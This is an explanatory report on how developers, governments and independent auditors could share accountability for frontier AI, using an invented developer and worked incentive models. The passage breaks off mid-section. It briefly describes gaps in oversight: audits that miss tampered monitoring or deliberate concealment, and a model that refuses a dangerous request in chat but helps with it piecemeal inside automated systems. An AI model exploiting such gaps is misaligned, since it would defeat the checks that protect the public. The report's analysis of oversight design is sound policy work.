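# How developers, governments and independent auditors divide accountability for frontier AI

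## The three parties and the tasks of accountability

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the systems that run on them. A few companies, called developers, train these models and know far more about them than anyone outside. Users, insurers, investors and legislators carry much of the risk but see little of the evidence. Accountability for frontier AI is the attempt to make developers explain, to someone who can act on a bad answer, what they built, how they tested it and why they thought it was safe enough to use or sell.

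Developers, governments and outside evaluators each claim a part in accountability for frontier AI. Developers check themselves, usually against a safety framework, which is a published account of the risks a company tracks, the thresholds it sets and what it will do when a model crosses them. Governments write laws, run testing institutes and can give a regulator the power to demand information or impose penalties. Outside evaluators, some non-profit and some commercial, test models or review company practices. An evaluator becomes an auditor when it assesses a model or company against a stated standard or claim and gives a conclusion for others to rely on. Most of the disagreement is about which of these bodies should do what, and it is hard to settle while "accountability" is used so loosely.

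### What accountability requires

A usable definition of accountability comes from public administration. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), which discusses the complaint that European Union institutions escaped scrutiny, Bovens defined it as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist.

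Under Bovens's definition, a company that only publishes a long safety report is transparent but not accountable, because no particular body has to read the report or question it. The obligation to give an account can be informal or self-imposed (he gives voluntary audits as an example), but the actor cannot be free to give whatever account it likes. He wrote "consequences" where others wrote "sanctions" because an ombudsman often secures redress without any formal power to punish. The consequences can also come from outside the forum, as when an audit office exposes waste and leaves it to parliament to put pressure on the minister.

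Outside AI evaluators work under a similar arrangement, with no power to punish anybody. *Theories of Change for AI Auditing*, by Apollo Research, which itself evaluates models, accepts that auditors' recommendations need regulatory authority behind them to improve safety. An evaluator can question and judge while a regulator imposes consequences, provided that the regulator exists, receives the findings and has the power to act on them.

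The definition fits frontier AI imperfectly because Bovens treats accountability as retrospective. He classes orders and other ways of directing conduct in advance as control, a wider category. Many important decisions about AI, such as whether to train a larger model or release one, are made after the checking happens. But Bovens also notes that people who expect to answer for their conduct adjust it beforehand, and that a parliamentary committee can make a minister justify a position before the minister leaves for a meeting in Brussels. Reviewing a model before release is similar to that committee's questioning.

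### Six tasks

*An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes Olsen's 2015 description of accountability as establishing facts and responsibility, formulating and applying standards, and building the capacity to sanction. For frontier AI, it is useful to divide these tasks further, because different parties can carry them out. For example, an invented developer, Larkfield, plans to release a model called L4 on Monday.

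1. Somebody sets the standard. Suppose it is that L4 must not give an untrained person substantial help in making a biological weapon.
2. Somebody produces the evidence: runs the tests, keeps the logs, records how the safeguards work.
3. Somebody checks the evidence. Were the tests hard enough? Is the model in the test report the one that customers will get? Did anyone leave out a bad result?
4. Somebody decides on training or release, which here means deciding whether L4 goes out on Monday.
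5. Somebody imposes consequences if Larkfield broke the standard or misreported the results.
6. Somebody checks the checkers, to learn whether the people who passed L4 did honest and competent work.

The last task is to hold the auditors themselves accountable. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), an early proposal for third-party auditing of AI, called for government and civil society to do this. One means is licensing, in which a public authority decides who may audit and can withdraw that permission. Another is the backcheck, in which a second independent body repeats the work behind a sample of an auditor's findings. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation, modeled on the board that oversees the auditors of public companies in the United States.

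No party is well placed for all six tasks. The table gives a rough first judgement.

| Task | Developer | Government | Outside evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the standard | Partly: knows the risks early, but would write its own rule | Well: public mandate and legal force, though slow to learn the technology | Partly: knows the methods, has no mandate |
| Produce the evidence | Well: holds the model, the records and the staff | Partly: can demand evidence, short of specialists | Partly: can add tests, needs access |
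| Check the evidence | Badly: judges its own work | Partly: has legal power, short of staff and skills | Well, if access and income do not depend on the findings |
| Decide on training or release | Partly: knows the system, profits from release | Partly: can forbid, may lack detail and speed | Badly: no mandate or legal power |
| Impose consequences | Badly: would have to punish itself | Well: fines, orders, courts | Badly: can publish or withhold approval |
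| Check the checkers | Badly: has an interest in lenient checkers | Well: can license and remove auditors | Partly: can review peers, who may be rivals or friends |

The developer's column reflects both the developer's knowledge and its self-interest. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers pursue capability, speed and market position while also judging whether their own systems are too dangerous to release, which pressures safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) recounts that, in older cases, Google dismissed researchers on its internal AI team and blocked them from publishing critiques of large language models, and Facebook reportedly suppressed its own researchers' warnings about bias and misinformation.

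Governments have the mandate and the legal power, but not necessarily the expertise. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology regularly tested facial recognition software for years without measuring demographic differences. According to Raji and colleagues, it began measuring them only after an outside audit, Gender Shades, exposed the problem. Brundage and colleagues think the shortage of skills is worse for frontier AI, where methods change quickly and private salaries are higher, and they conclude that private bodies should do most of the auditing under public oversight. Several of them work for organisations that would do this auditing, which gives them an interest in the conclusion but doesn't make it wrong.

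In *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, a talk that draws on a review of, by her estimate, hundreds of assessment efforts, Bogen observes that outside evaluators with no tie to a company are free to raise concerns but often lack the access to look deeply. They may not even be able to tell whether the data they receive are accurate. Independence and access therefore tend to trade off, and arrangements such as embedded evaluators, whose staff work inside a developer, are attempts to get more of both.

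### First, second and third parties

People who write about auditing sort checks by who performs them and for whom. Larkfield's own safety team does first-party checking when it tests L4. If Larkfield hires a security firm to attack L4's safeguards and report to its managers for their own use, the firm is a second party. A third party is an independent body that checks L4 for the benefit of others, such as customers, regulators or the public.

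Writers use "second party" and "third party" differently. For Raji and colleagues, the second party is the other side of a contract, such as a public agency testing software it plans to buy, or someone that side hires. The advocacy groups Accountable Tech, AI Now and EPIC use "second-party" for the company's contracted vendors, and the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) quotes them in *Facilitate Internal and Independent Evaluations* (2024). Others would call Larkfield's security firm a third party simply because it is a separate company. Raji and colleagues themselves give a third-party example in which Facebook engaged a non-profit to assess the human rights impact of its entry into Myanmar.

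It is safer to ask who chose the checker, who pays it, who sees the full findings and who can stop their publication. The power to stop publication can matter a good deal. When the consulting company ORCAA audited HireVue's hiring software, HireVue controlled what was published, and conflicting accounts of the results followed. Raji and colleagues cite this as a case where such control compromised a hired consultant's work.

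First-party checking still has value. Internal teams can find a problem in time to change the design, and their records give outsiders something to verify. NTIA favoured a mix of internal and independent evaluation for these reasons, and added that legal requirements might be necessary. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, also describes a mix, in which internal teams assess the risk and third parties may confirm or supplement the assessment "where appropriate". The three advocacy groups objected that regimes which rely on first- and second-party audits strengthen the leading companies and weaken regulators. Nearly everyone accepts some outside checking, but they disagree over whether the developer should decide when it is appropriate.

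### Audits, tests, inspections and investigations

A capability test measures what a model can do. Larkfield might give L4 a set of laboratory problems and record how many it solves. As Brundage and colleagues note, the worst behaviour a tester finds is only a lower bound on the worst the system could do. Nobody can judge the result, either, until someone has said what score would be too high.

In an audit, the auditor compares evidence with a standard or a claim and states how far they agree. The evidence can include test results, minutes, logs and interviews. An auditor might find that Larkfield ran excellent tests on L4 but that the executives who approved the release never saw the results. Brundage and colleagues' definition of frontier AI auditing requires deep access to non-public information and covers company practices as well as models. They judged that auditing of this kind did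 not yet exist at the end of 2025, although they counted a few recent reviews as early examples of its lowest level.

Inspection differs from audit mainly in legal power. A public inspector can enter Larkfield's offices and read its records without its consent. Raji and colleagues, who surveyed audit schemes in finance, health, transport and other fields, treat full public inspection as an extreme form of third-party auditing. They found that regulators with limited staff tend to inspect after a complaint or a warning sign instead of inspecting everyone.

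An incident investigator starts with an event and asks what happened and why, as the US National Transportation Safety Board does after crashes of self-driving cars. Suppose that in March someone uses L4 to break into a hospital's network. The investigator may find that Larkfield met its standard in full and that the standard was wrong. An earlier audit that passed L4 would then have applied the standard correctly without protecting the hospital.

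Confusing these activities causes practical problems. Bogen gives the example of "red teaming", a term some people use for a broad search for unforeseen problems and others for a narrow test of one line of attack. Either could satisfy a law that requires red teaming without stating its purpose. Similarly, Larkfield could truthfully announce that outside experts had tested L4, and many readers would think someone had audited the company.

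### Three ways the roles blur

The division of tasks can fail in three ways, all called "blurring" here. One party may perform two tasks that should check each other (combination). One party may control another through money, access or appointment (dependence). Finally, no party may be clearly responsible for a task (a gap).

Every organisation performs several tasks, but combining them needs care when one task is meant to catch errors or self-interest in another. It is normal for Larkfield to test L4 and also decide whether to release it. But if tests on Thursday show that L4 exceeds the danger threshold, and on Friday the executives who want a Monday launch raise the threshold, it no longer restrains their decision. Governments and evaluators can also combine tasks that should check each other. A state institute that helps design L4's safeguards and then certifies them is assessing its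 own work, and so is an evaluator that sells Larkfield advice before auditing the result.

Dependence can weaken accountability even when the tasks are formally assigned to different parties. Larkfield's auditor is a separate organisation with its own board, but Larkfield chose it, provides 40% of its income and will decide whether it sees the next model. Larkfield also holds a redaction right, a contractual power to remove information from the auditor's report before publication. This dependence can push the auditor towards a gentler conclusion without anyone asking for one. Brundage and colleagues describe this pressure among real evaluators, who need developers' goodwill for access to future models. They argue that making the fee independent of the result is not enough, since the auditor may still believe that later work depends on a favourable finding. Rules in other fields often treat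 receiving 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees from one client as a threat to independence, but there are so few frontier developers that a specialised auditor might struggle to stay below such a limit.

Dependence can also arise through government. A minister who wants L4 to succeed as a national product could appoint a friendly head of the regulator. This may end in capture, where the regulator comes to serve the interests of those it checks.

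Accountability can have gaps even when every party does its job. Suppose the evaluator finds that L4's safeguards fail in one attempt out of ten, and tells Larkfield. Larkfield releases the model and mentions that outside experts reviewed it. The evaluator is bound by a confidentiality agreement and assumes that the regulator knows about the finding. The regulator may read Larkfield's safety framework but has no power over the release, so no one is responsible for imposing consequences. Bovens discusses a related difficulty, the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a decision that outsiders cannot tell who should answer for it. He was writing about people within large public organisations, but spreading the work over several organisations seems unlikely to help. Gaps can also appear after release. If Larkfield changes L4 a month later, the evaluator's findings may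 no longer hold, and Brundage and colleagues report that developers frequently update systems without giving outsiders early access for a new assessment.

Each condition needs a different repair. Combination requires moving a task to someone else, dependence requires changing who pays, admits or appoints the checker, and a gap requires giving the task to a named body with the power to do it. These repairs can interfere with each other. If Larkfield handed all testing of L4 to outsiders, it would end one combination, but the evidence would then come from people who know the model less well. Not every close relationship is harmful. Companies hire penetration testers to break into their computer systems and then help fix the weaknesses, and Brundage and colleagues take this as evidence that a checker can cooperate with a client and still test it adversarially. How much harm blurring does in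 a given case is an empirical question.

Late in 2026, developers hold most of the evidence about frontier models and largely decide who else may see it. Few outsiders could check it even with full access. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full time on specialised safety evaluation of frontier AI. METR, one of the main non-profit evaluators, had between 21 and 50 staff, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had over 100 technical staff. Governments say they want more evaluation capacity outside the state. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), which brings together nine countries and the European Union, called third-party evaluators crucial to trusted adoption of advanced AI. Most of the legal duties that might settle who must check what are new or still pending.

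## Theoretical arguments about who should check whom

Suppose an auditor hired by Larkfield, the invented developer, finds that L4's safeguards are weaker than the company claims. The auditor may lose its client if it writes a strict report, but it may lose far more if it writes a lenient one and somebody later discovers what it left out. Much of the theory about who should check whom is about this choice and how a government could change the risks of each option.

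### When leniency pays

For an auditor that cares only about money, leniency pays when

(chance of losing the client if strict) × (future fees) > (chance of discovery if lenient) × (penalty).

Suppose an auditor that writes a strict report has a 40% chance of losing Larkfield as a client, and with it future fees worth 50 (in units of $10,000, say). A lenient report has a 5% chance of being discovered, which would bring a penalty of 200. The expected cost is 0.4 × 50 = 20 for the strict report and 0.05 × 200 = 10 for the lenient one, so the auditor has a financial incentive to be lenient even though nobody has offered a bribe or made a threat.

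If the chance of discovery rises to 0.15, leniency costs the auditor 30 on average, and the auditor does better by being strict. A regulator could reach 0.15 by ordering a backcheck of one audit in five, if the backcheckers catch three out of four lenient reports. Raising the penalty is less dependable. If the chance of discovery stayed at 0.05, the penalty would have to exceed 400, which an auditor with assets of 250 could not pay.

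Random assignment removes the left side instead. If a public body picks the auditor at random, Larkfield cannot replace a strict auditor with a more lenient one, so the 0.4 falls to zero and even the original expected penalty of 10 is enough. This works only if the auditor has nothing else to lose by annoying Larkfield. If the auditor also sells consulting to Larkfield, part of the left side remains.

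The example assumes that the auditor knows all four numbers, is neutral about risk, decides once and wins no new customers by being strict. Professional pride would make real auditors stricter than this, and so would a reputation for toughness, if the people who rely on audits can tell strict audits from lenient ones. The small number of frontier developers would make them more lenient, and a figure of 50 may well be too low.

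*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2012) models a fuller version of this problem for credit rating agencies, which grade the risk that a bond or a package of loans will default and collect their fees from the issuer. In the model, an investment is equally likely to be good or bad. A good one never defaults, and a bad one defaults with probability *p*. The agency receives a private signal about which type it is, and the signal is right with probability *e*. The issuer sees the proposed rating and pays the fee only if it wants the rating published, so a bad rating earns the agency nothing. If the agency gives a good rating against its signal and the investment defaults, investors discover the lie and the agency loses its reputation, worth *ρ*.

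After a bad signal, the investment is bad with probability *e*, so the expected cost of lying is *e* × *p* × *ρ*. The agency inflates the rating when its fee exceeds that cost. With *e* = 0.8, *p* = 0.25 and *ρ* = 100, the threshold is 20. The comparison is the same as in the Larkfield example, except that here an honest agency is certain to lose its current fee, rather than risking future fees.

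In Bolton and colleagues' model of credit rating agencies, some investors are "trusting" and take ratings at face value. Agencies inflate ratings more when there are more of these investors and when failures are less likely to expose a lie, and both conditions tend to hold in a boom. Agencies also inflate ratings more for clients who come back often or bring a lot of business. An auditor of frontier AI faces similar conditions, because it has few clients, all of them large, and the industry is booming.

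The model probably overstates how easily lies are discovered. It assumes that after a default investors can always tell whether the agency lied, an assumption its designers call "somewhat extreme". An unsafe AI model might run for years without a catastrophe. If one occurred, an investigator would still have to work out whether the auditor had been dishonest or the best available tests had missed the problem.

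### Shopping for a pass

An unsafe developer can get a pass even when every auditor is honest. Suppose five auditors each have a 0.1 chance of mistakenly passing an unsafe developer, and their mistakes are independent. If the developer may try all five, the probability that they all fail it is 0.9^5, or about 0.59, so the probability that at least one passes it is about 0.41.

Shopping for an auditor also makes a pass less informative. Suppose half of all developers are unsafe and each auditor passes a safe developer nine times in ten. With one assigned auditor, about 10% of the developers holding a pass are unsafe. If each developer may try five auditors, about 29% are.

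The calculation assumes that Larkfield can easily try again, that one pass is enough, that it can hide its refusals and that the auditors' errors are independent. If all five auditors use the same tests and share the same blind spot, the chance of a false pass stays at 0.1. Hiding the refusals adds most to the risk. If Larkfield had to publish all five results, an unsafe model would pass a majority of the audits less than 1% of the time, and the five auditors together would be a better check than any one of them.

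In Skreta and Veldkamp's 2009 model of credit ratings, as Bolton and colleagues describe it, agencies truthfully report what they know, but noisier information gives issuers more room to shop for a favorable rating and exploit naive buyers. AI evaluation is a young field with imprecise methods, so shopping for favorable results could be a problem there even if the evaluators are honest.

Bolton and colleagues model ratings shopping and ratings inflation together, and their result is a problem for anyone who wants auditors to compete. Two rating agencies could in principle give investors more information than one. But for a broad range of parameter values the market works less well with two, because the issuer can buy only the better rating and show it to trusting investors. In a two-period version, where reputation arises within the model, this holds for all parameter values.

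They also tested a reform that New York's attorney general had agreed with the three main agencies, under which issuers pay before they see the rating. In the model this ends inflation, since the fee no longer depends on the rating. Shopping continues, so they add compulsory disclosure of every rating an issuer requests, though an issuer can still avoid an agency it expects to be strict. An agency paid in advance also has less reason to invest in accuracy, so they want someone to oversee its methods.

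### Who guards the regulator

Backchecks, penalties and random assignment all need a regulator willing to use them. Ayres and Braithwaite (1991), in *Tripartism*, asked how to keep a regulator honest without making it useless. They treat the relationship between an agency and a firm as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by cheating a cooperative partner but both do badly if both cheat. Two sides that expect to meet again have a reason to cooperate. But the conditions that encourage cooperation often encourage capture and corruption too. The usual defences are to limit officials' discretion, give one agency several industries and rotate its staff, but these also hinder cooperation.

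In Ayres and Braithwaite's model, a captured agency gives some weight to the firm's interests alongside its own. This makes it less tempted to be harsh with a cooperative firm, which can leave both sides better off, but also less willing to retaliate against a firm that evades the rules. They conclude that some forms of capture are desirable, and they would give public interest groups a formal role in regulation to prevent the harmful forms.

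Such a group does not need to attend every meeting. Their example is an Australian consumer federation that could send people to only about 50 standard-setting committees at a time in the early 1980s. The national standards body still warned the federation when a new standard raised safety issues, because it expected political trouble if the federation found out later.

In *Responsive regulation*, a later summary, Braithwaite puts the point more strongly, arguing that without some third party "regulation will be captured and corrupted by money power". This third party would watch the regulator as well as the firm. An auditor paid by Larkfield cannot do that job, because the same money could corrupt it. For frontier AI, the candidates would be consumer groups, unions or research bodies with other sources of income. Some of what they would need to see, such as the ways around L4's biological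 safeguards, is dangerous to share widely.

It is also unclear who would choose the groups, or who would stop industry from influencing them. *Tripartism* mentions proposals to choose them through elections, or through vouchers that citizens give to the groups they prefer. A critical reply, *Self-interest and responsive regulation*, argues that Ayres and Braithwaite underrate the many subtle ways interest groups exert influence, and doubts that their reforms would make regulation serve the general welfare. Ayres and Braithwaite called their own case "purely theoretical" and asked others to find out where it holds.

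### The case against strict separation

People who object to strict separation mostly have two worries: outsiders know less, and divided responsibility gives everyone somebody else to blame.

One example of the first worry is what Brundage and colleagues call "abstraction errors", in which an auditor is right about the thing it examined but wrong about the company. Larkfield's public version of L4 might be well controlled while an internal version has more permissions and fewer safeguards, and an outsider who does not know that the internal version exists will not ask about it. L4 might refuse a dangerous request in a chat but help with it piece by piece as part of a larger automated system. Or the public service might be secure while the model is easy to steal from the servers that store it.

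Suppose, using invented numbers, that Larkfield's own team would find a hidden danger in L4 80% of the time, but its managers pass bad news to the regulator only 60% of the time. The regulator would then hear about the danger in 48% of cases. An outside auditor who always reports what it finds, but finds the danger only 40% of the time, would do worse. If both check, and their chances are independent, the regulator would hear in about 69% of cases.

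That gain disappears if each side relaxes because the other is also checking. If the two figures fall from 48% and 40% to 25% each, the regulator hears about the problem in only 44% of cases, which is worse than relying on Larkfield's team alone. Responsibility can also become unclear after an accident. Larkfield can say that the auditor passed L4, the auditor can say that it relied on Larkfield's documents, and the regulator can say that it licensed a qualified auditor. Brundage and colleagues propose that a lead auditor coordinate the specialists and take responsibility for the whole audit, and that company staff make formal statements of fact to the auditor. This would at least make clear who is answerable for a false statement and who for a careless check.

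The argument from knowledge supports deep access and long acquaintance, but it does not show that Larkfield should choose or pay its auditor. A public body could assign an auditor to Larkfield for several years and pay for it from a levy, so the auditor could learn the company without depending on its goodwill for income. The auditor may still grow sympathetic to the company, which is why Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, accept that long partnerships are efficient but want to rotate assessors after a set period.

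### Licensed private checkers

The best-known proposals for overseeing frontier AI use private checkers licensed by government. In 2023, Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of the developer Anthropic proposed "regulatory markets", in which government sets the required safety outcomes and licenses private regulators, and developers must buy oversight from one of them. The policy analyst Keller Scholl writes in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that these regulators could impose meaningful penalties on a developer without having to drop it as a client.

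A closely related proposal relies on independent verification organisations (IVOs). Dean Ball, a policy writer who compares the arrangement to bank supervision, argued for a version he calls "private governance", and the non-profit Fathom turned it into model legislation. *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, published in AI Frontiers, summarises the reasoning that government is short of expertise, fixed rules go out of date, and competition should keep private verifiers' methods current. Brundage and colleagues also cite the shortage of government expertise in their case for private auditing. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House in July 2026, would require the largest developers to retain licensed IVOs.

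Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* proposes that separate entities build AI models, test them and set the standards. An independent verification organization (IVO) would examine the models with its own tools, rather than only confirm that a developer had done what it claimed. Verification would be compulsory for catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons or loss of control over an AI system, and voluntary for ordinary harm to people and property. Developers would join the voluntary part for market advantage, legal clarity and access to insurance.

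Scholl thinks competition between IVOs will ruin this scheme. Developers want little oversight, and some of their customers may want the same, since neither group bears all the harm from a disaster. An IVO that requires more than the government's minimum is slower and more expensive than its rivals, so it loses business. He points to the credit rating agencies before 2008, which the government also certified. Random assignment would stop developers from picking the easiest IVO, but Scholl says it would also remove the competition that is supposed to improve the science of testing.

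Supporters of IVOs can reply that a lenient IVO would lose its licence. In the earlier example, suppose the licence is worth 1,000 to the auditor and the chance of discovery is 0.05. If the regulator always withdraws the licence on discovering leniency, the expected penalty is 50, which exceeds the 20 that strictness costs. But the regulator may not always follow through. If it withdraws the licence in only one case out of ten, the expected penalty falls to 5. Strictness is more profitable only if the regulator withdraws it in more than four cases out of ten. Scholl doubts that a government would withdraw a licence, since governments have avoided destroying large accounting firms for fear of leaving too few. With only three or four IVOs able to test a frontier model, a regulator would have the same fear.

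Ayres and Braithwaite studied this kind of threat in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). Among 96 Australian agencies, one group had enormous powers, such as closing a broadcaster by revoking its licence, but hardly ever used them. The book suggests that such powers can encourage cooperation, though the data could not show whether these agencies achieved more than others. It also warns that a regulator that rarely uses a severe power is vulnerable the first time it tries to, and recommends penalties that increase in steps. For IVOs, these might be fines, closer supervision and a temporary ban on new clients. They would make the licence threat more credible, because the regulator could punish a careless auditor without revoking its licence.

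The other reply is that outcome-based standards prevent lax checking, because government judges an IVO by whether the systems it passes are safe. This is a good answer for harms that happen often, since an IVO whose clients leak customer data every few months will soon look worse than its rivals. But if lenient checking raises the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, the lenient IVO still has a 95% chance of a clean record after five years. A regulator would have to rely on test scores and backchecks instead, and somebody would have to decide how hard the tests should be.

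Fathom concedes part of this. It says that a competitive marketplace fits the voluntary tier more naturally than the compulsory one, and it leaves open whether there should be only a single IVO, so on catastrophic risk it is closer to Scholl than the dispute suggests. Auditors might also still compete under random assignment if a regulator gave more work to those who did well in backchecks, but they would be competing to satisfy the regulator. Nobody knows how well that would work for AI, but researchers in the Indian state of Gujarat have tried random assignment, central payment and backchecks together on pollution auditors.

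### How deep the check goes

An auditor with perfect incentives can still miss a lot if it has little information. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. Their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Time and access | Can find | Can miss | Independence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a model, some internal documents | Dangers that standard tests reveal, glaring gaps in documents | Abilities that need expert effort to draw out, hidden systems, any deliberate concealment | Disclosure of conflicts | $300,000–600,000 |
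| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to model internals, logs, release records, interviews | Sloppy practice, cherry-picked tests, policies that staff ignore | Problems outside the sample, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud | Cooling-off periods, varied income, disclosed terms | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access and authority to examine anything | Most concealment, large undisclosed training runs | Tampered monitoring, collusion among several parties | Money from a source other than the developer | Several million dollars a year |
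| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several separately chosen teams, short-notice inspections, hardware checks | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Wholly new methods of evasion | Government probably involved | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, the auditor relies largely on what the company tells it. It might conclude, for example, that three weeks of testing found no evidence of reliable help with novel cyberattacks. At AAL-2, it repeats a sample of the company's tests and checks that the model it examined is the one customers get. At AAL-4, the evidence should convince a reader who assumes the company is trying to cheat. Brundage and colleagues borrow this level partly from arms control and suggest that the United States and China might need it to verify an agreement on AI.

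They proposed starting every frontier developer at AAL-1 and soon moving the leading companies up to AAL-2. AAL-1 was achievable in January 2026, and they expected AAL-2 to be achievable by the middle of that year. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if large investments began soon.

The levels tie the auditor's independence to the depth of the audit, which seems a mistake for payment. Only AAL-3 requires the money to come from someone other than the developer, so both levels recommended for now allow the developer to pay. Paying the auditor through a third party doesn't require the new security methods that full access to every model does. A shallow audit also gives a lenient auditor more room, because it relies more on judgement and on the company's statements. Brundage and colleagues do say that other ways of paying need urgent exploration, and outside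 payment could start at AAL-1.

The scheme divides the work of building this profession among several groups. Governments would set up the "auditor of auditors", require audits when they buy AI for sensitive uses, and protect good-faith researchers from legal action. Evaluators would create an accreditation programme. Developers, philanthropists, investors and insurers would pay for studies of audit quality, and the leading developers would volunteer for trials of the deeper levels of auditing.

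### Putting the money in a pool

Koivula and Tlaie want frontier developers to pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which they estimate at roughly $10 million to $50 million for companies with capital spending of $19 billion to $100 billion. At the $1 million per AAL-2 audit estimated above, $10 million would buy about ten audits. An independent non-profit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society, and would set minimum requirements for assessors. Assessors would also have a protected channel for reporting interference.

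A pool greatly reduces the left side of the leniency inequality, since no single developer can dismiss a strict assessor, but it may not eliminate it. Koivula and Tlaie propose that the industry's own Frontier Model Forum start the fund and provide the first money. If all the contributors prefer lenient assessors, they can press for them together or contribute less the next year. A compulsory levy, collected by government and spent by a board that developers do not appoint, would be harder for developers to influence, but no harder for the government.

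Assessors also depend on developers for access, not only for money. If the fund sends an assessor to Larkfield and Larkfield gives it two days with L4 and no documents, the assessor is financially independent but can find out very little. Koivula and Tlaie say that assessors must have sufficient access, but a fund cannot compel it. A regulator would have to do that, or the fund would need the right to publish Larkfield's refusal.

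### Whether insurers can price rare catastrophes

AI Frontiers' essay, which the Institute for Law and AI has republished, proposes mandatory liability insurance as a solution to the problem of the hired referee. An insurer that is lenient about Larkfield's safety has to pay claims from its own capital when something goes wrong, so it has a reason to be strict even if no regulator would discover the leniency. *Tripartism* mentions a similar pattern in ordinary product safety, where insurers pushed for tough standards because those standards reduced their losses.

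For this to work, an insurer must be able to price the risk sensibly. If a catastrophe would cause $100 billion in damage, the expected loss per year is $1 billion at a yearly chance of 1 in 100, $100 million at 1 in 1,000, and $10 million at 1 in 10,000. The insurer cannot tell from experience which chance is right. Ten developers operating for three years without a catastrophe provide 30 developer-years of evidence, which is still compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a yearly chance of more than 9%. Showing that the chance is below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 developer-years without a catastrophe, with models that stay the same throughout.

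Even a correct estimate would not give the insurer the right incentive, because no insurer would cover the whole loss. If it covers $5 billion of the $100 billion, a safeguard that halves a 1-in-1,000 annual risk saves society $50 million a year on average but saves the insurer only $2.5 million. If that safeguard costs Larkfield $10 million a year, the insurer has little financial reason to insist on it. Government could promise to pay losses above the insurer's limit, which would protect victims but make the insurer's incentive no stronger.

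Insurers cope with a single disaster by spreading its cost over many customers, but this helps less if several developers share the same weakness and have to claim together. Koivula and Tlaie think the systemic and global nature of AI risk makes it harder to use premiums as an incentive, and they want stronger liability law as well. Brundage and colleagues report that insurers have asked governments about excluding AI risks from their policies, which suggests that insurers have little confidence in pricing them. Competition could also let developers shop around for leniency again, because the insurer with the most optimistic estimate of the risk offers the lowest premium.

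Insurers can quote a price for covering a rare catastrophe, but they have little way of knowing whether it is right. They should do better with frequent, limited harms such as data leaks, faulty code and fraud, where claims arrive quickly enough to correct a bad estimate. An insurer could still refuse to cover L4 until Larkfield passed an audit, but someone else would have to decide what the audit should require on catastrophic risk.

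### The designs by task

The table compares the designs by the six tasks of accountability. The last column describes compulsory liability insurance in general.

| Task | Regulatory markets | Licensed IVOs (Fathom) | Assurance levels (Brundage and colleagues) | Pooled fund (Koivula and Tlaie) | Mandatory insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the standard | Government sets outcomes, private regulators the detail | Government sets outcomes | Law, company policies and industry practice | Industry, academics and non-profits together | Law sets liability, insurers set terms of cover |
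| Produce the evidence | Developer | Developer, with the IVO's own tests | Developer, with more outside tests at higher levels | Developer, with assessors' tests | Developer, at the insurer's request |
| Check the evidence | Private regulator | IVO | Accredited auditor | Assessor chosen by the fund | Insurer or its contractor |
| Decide on training or release | Developer, within the private regulator's rules | Developer, unless a court or government stops it | Developer | Developer | Developer, if it can get cover |
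| Impose consequences | Private regulator and government | Government; the IVO can refuse to certify | Government, customers and insurers | Largely left to others | Insurer through premiums, courts through damages |
| Check the checkers | Government, through licences | Government, through licences | "Auditor of auditors" | The fund | Insurer's own losses, and insurance supervisors |

The designs overlap less than their supporters' arguments suggest. A pooled fund determines who pays the auditor but has almost no bearing on consequences. Licensing provides oversight of auditors but can still let a developer choose the one it prefers. A government could combine the designs by licensing auditors, paying them from a levy, assigning them by lot and requiring insurance for ordinary harms.

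All five proposals leave Larkfield to produce most of the evidence, and none gives the auditor the final decision on release. According to Fathom, they differ most on who could stop a dangerous deployment. The federal discussion draft of June 2026 would let attorneys general ask a court to stop one. Anthropic's proposal would let government block or deter a release after a bad outside assessment, while OpenAI's would give government only an advisory role. If L4 fails its audit on Friday, stopping it before Monday would require a judge under the federal draft, or an official prepared to act over the weekend under Anthropic's proposal. Under OpenAI's, the decision would stay with Larkfield.

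## Experiments and statistical studies of auditors' incentives

The evidence on what happens when a company no longer picks and pays its auditor comes from textile mills in India, garages in New York State, factories that supply foreign brands, and accounting firms. None of it concerns AI. The best evidence is a field experiment on industrial pollution, in which researchers changed auditors' incentives and then checked whether the auditors told the truth.

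### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Normally, the plant hires and pays a private audit firm. A team from the firm visits for about a day in each of three seasons, samples the waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

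The formal safeguards are strict. The regulator recertifies each audit team every two years, a team may audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm may audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. Auditors who file inaccurate reports can lose their certification. A plant that files no audit risks closure and the loss of its water and electricity.

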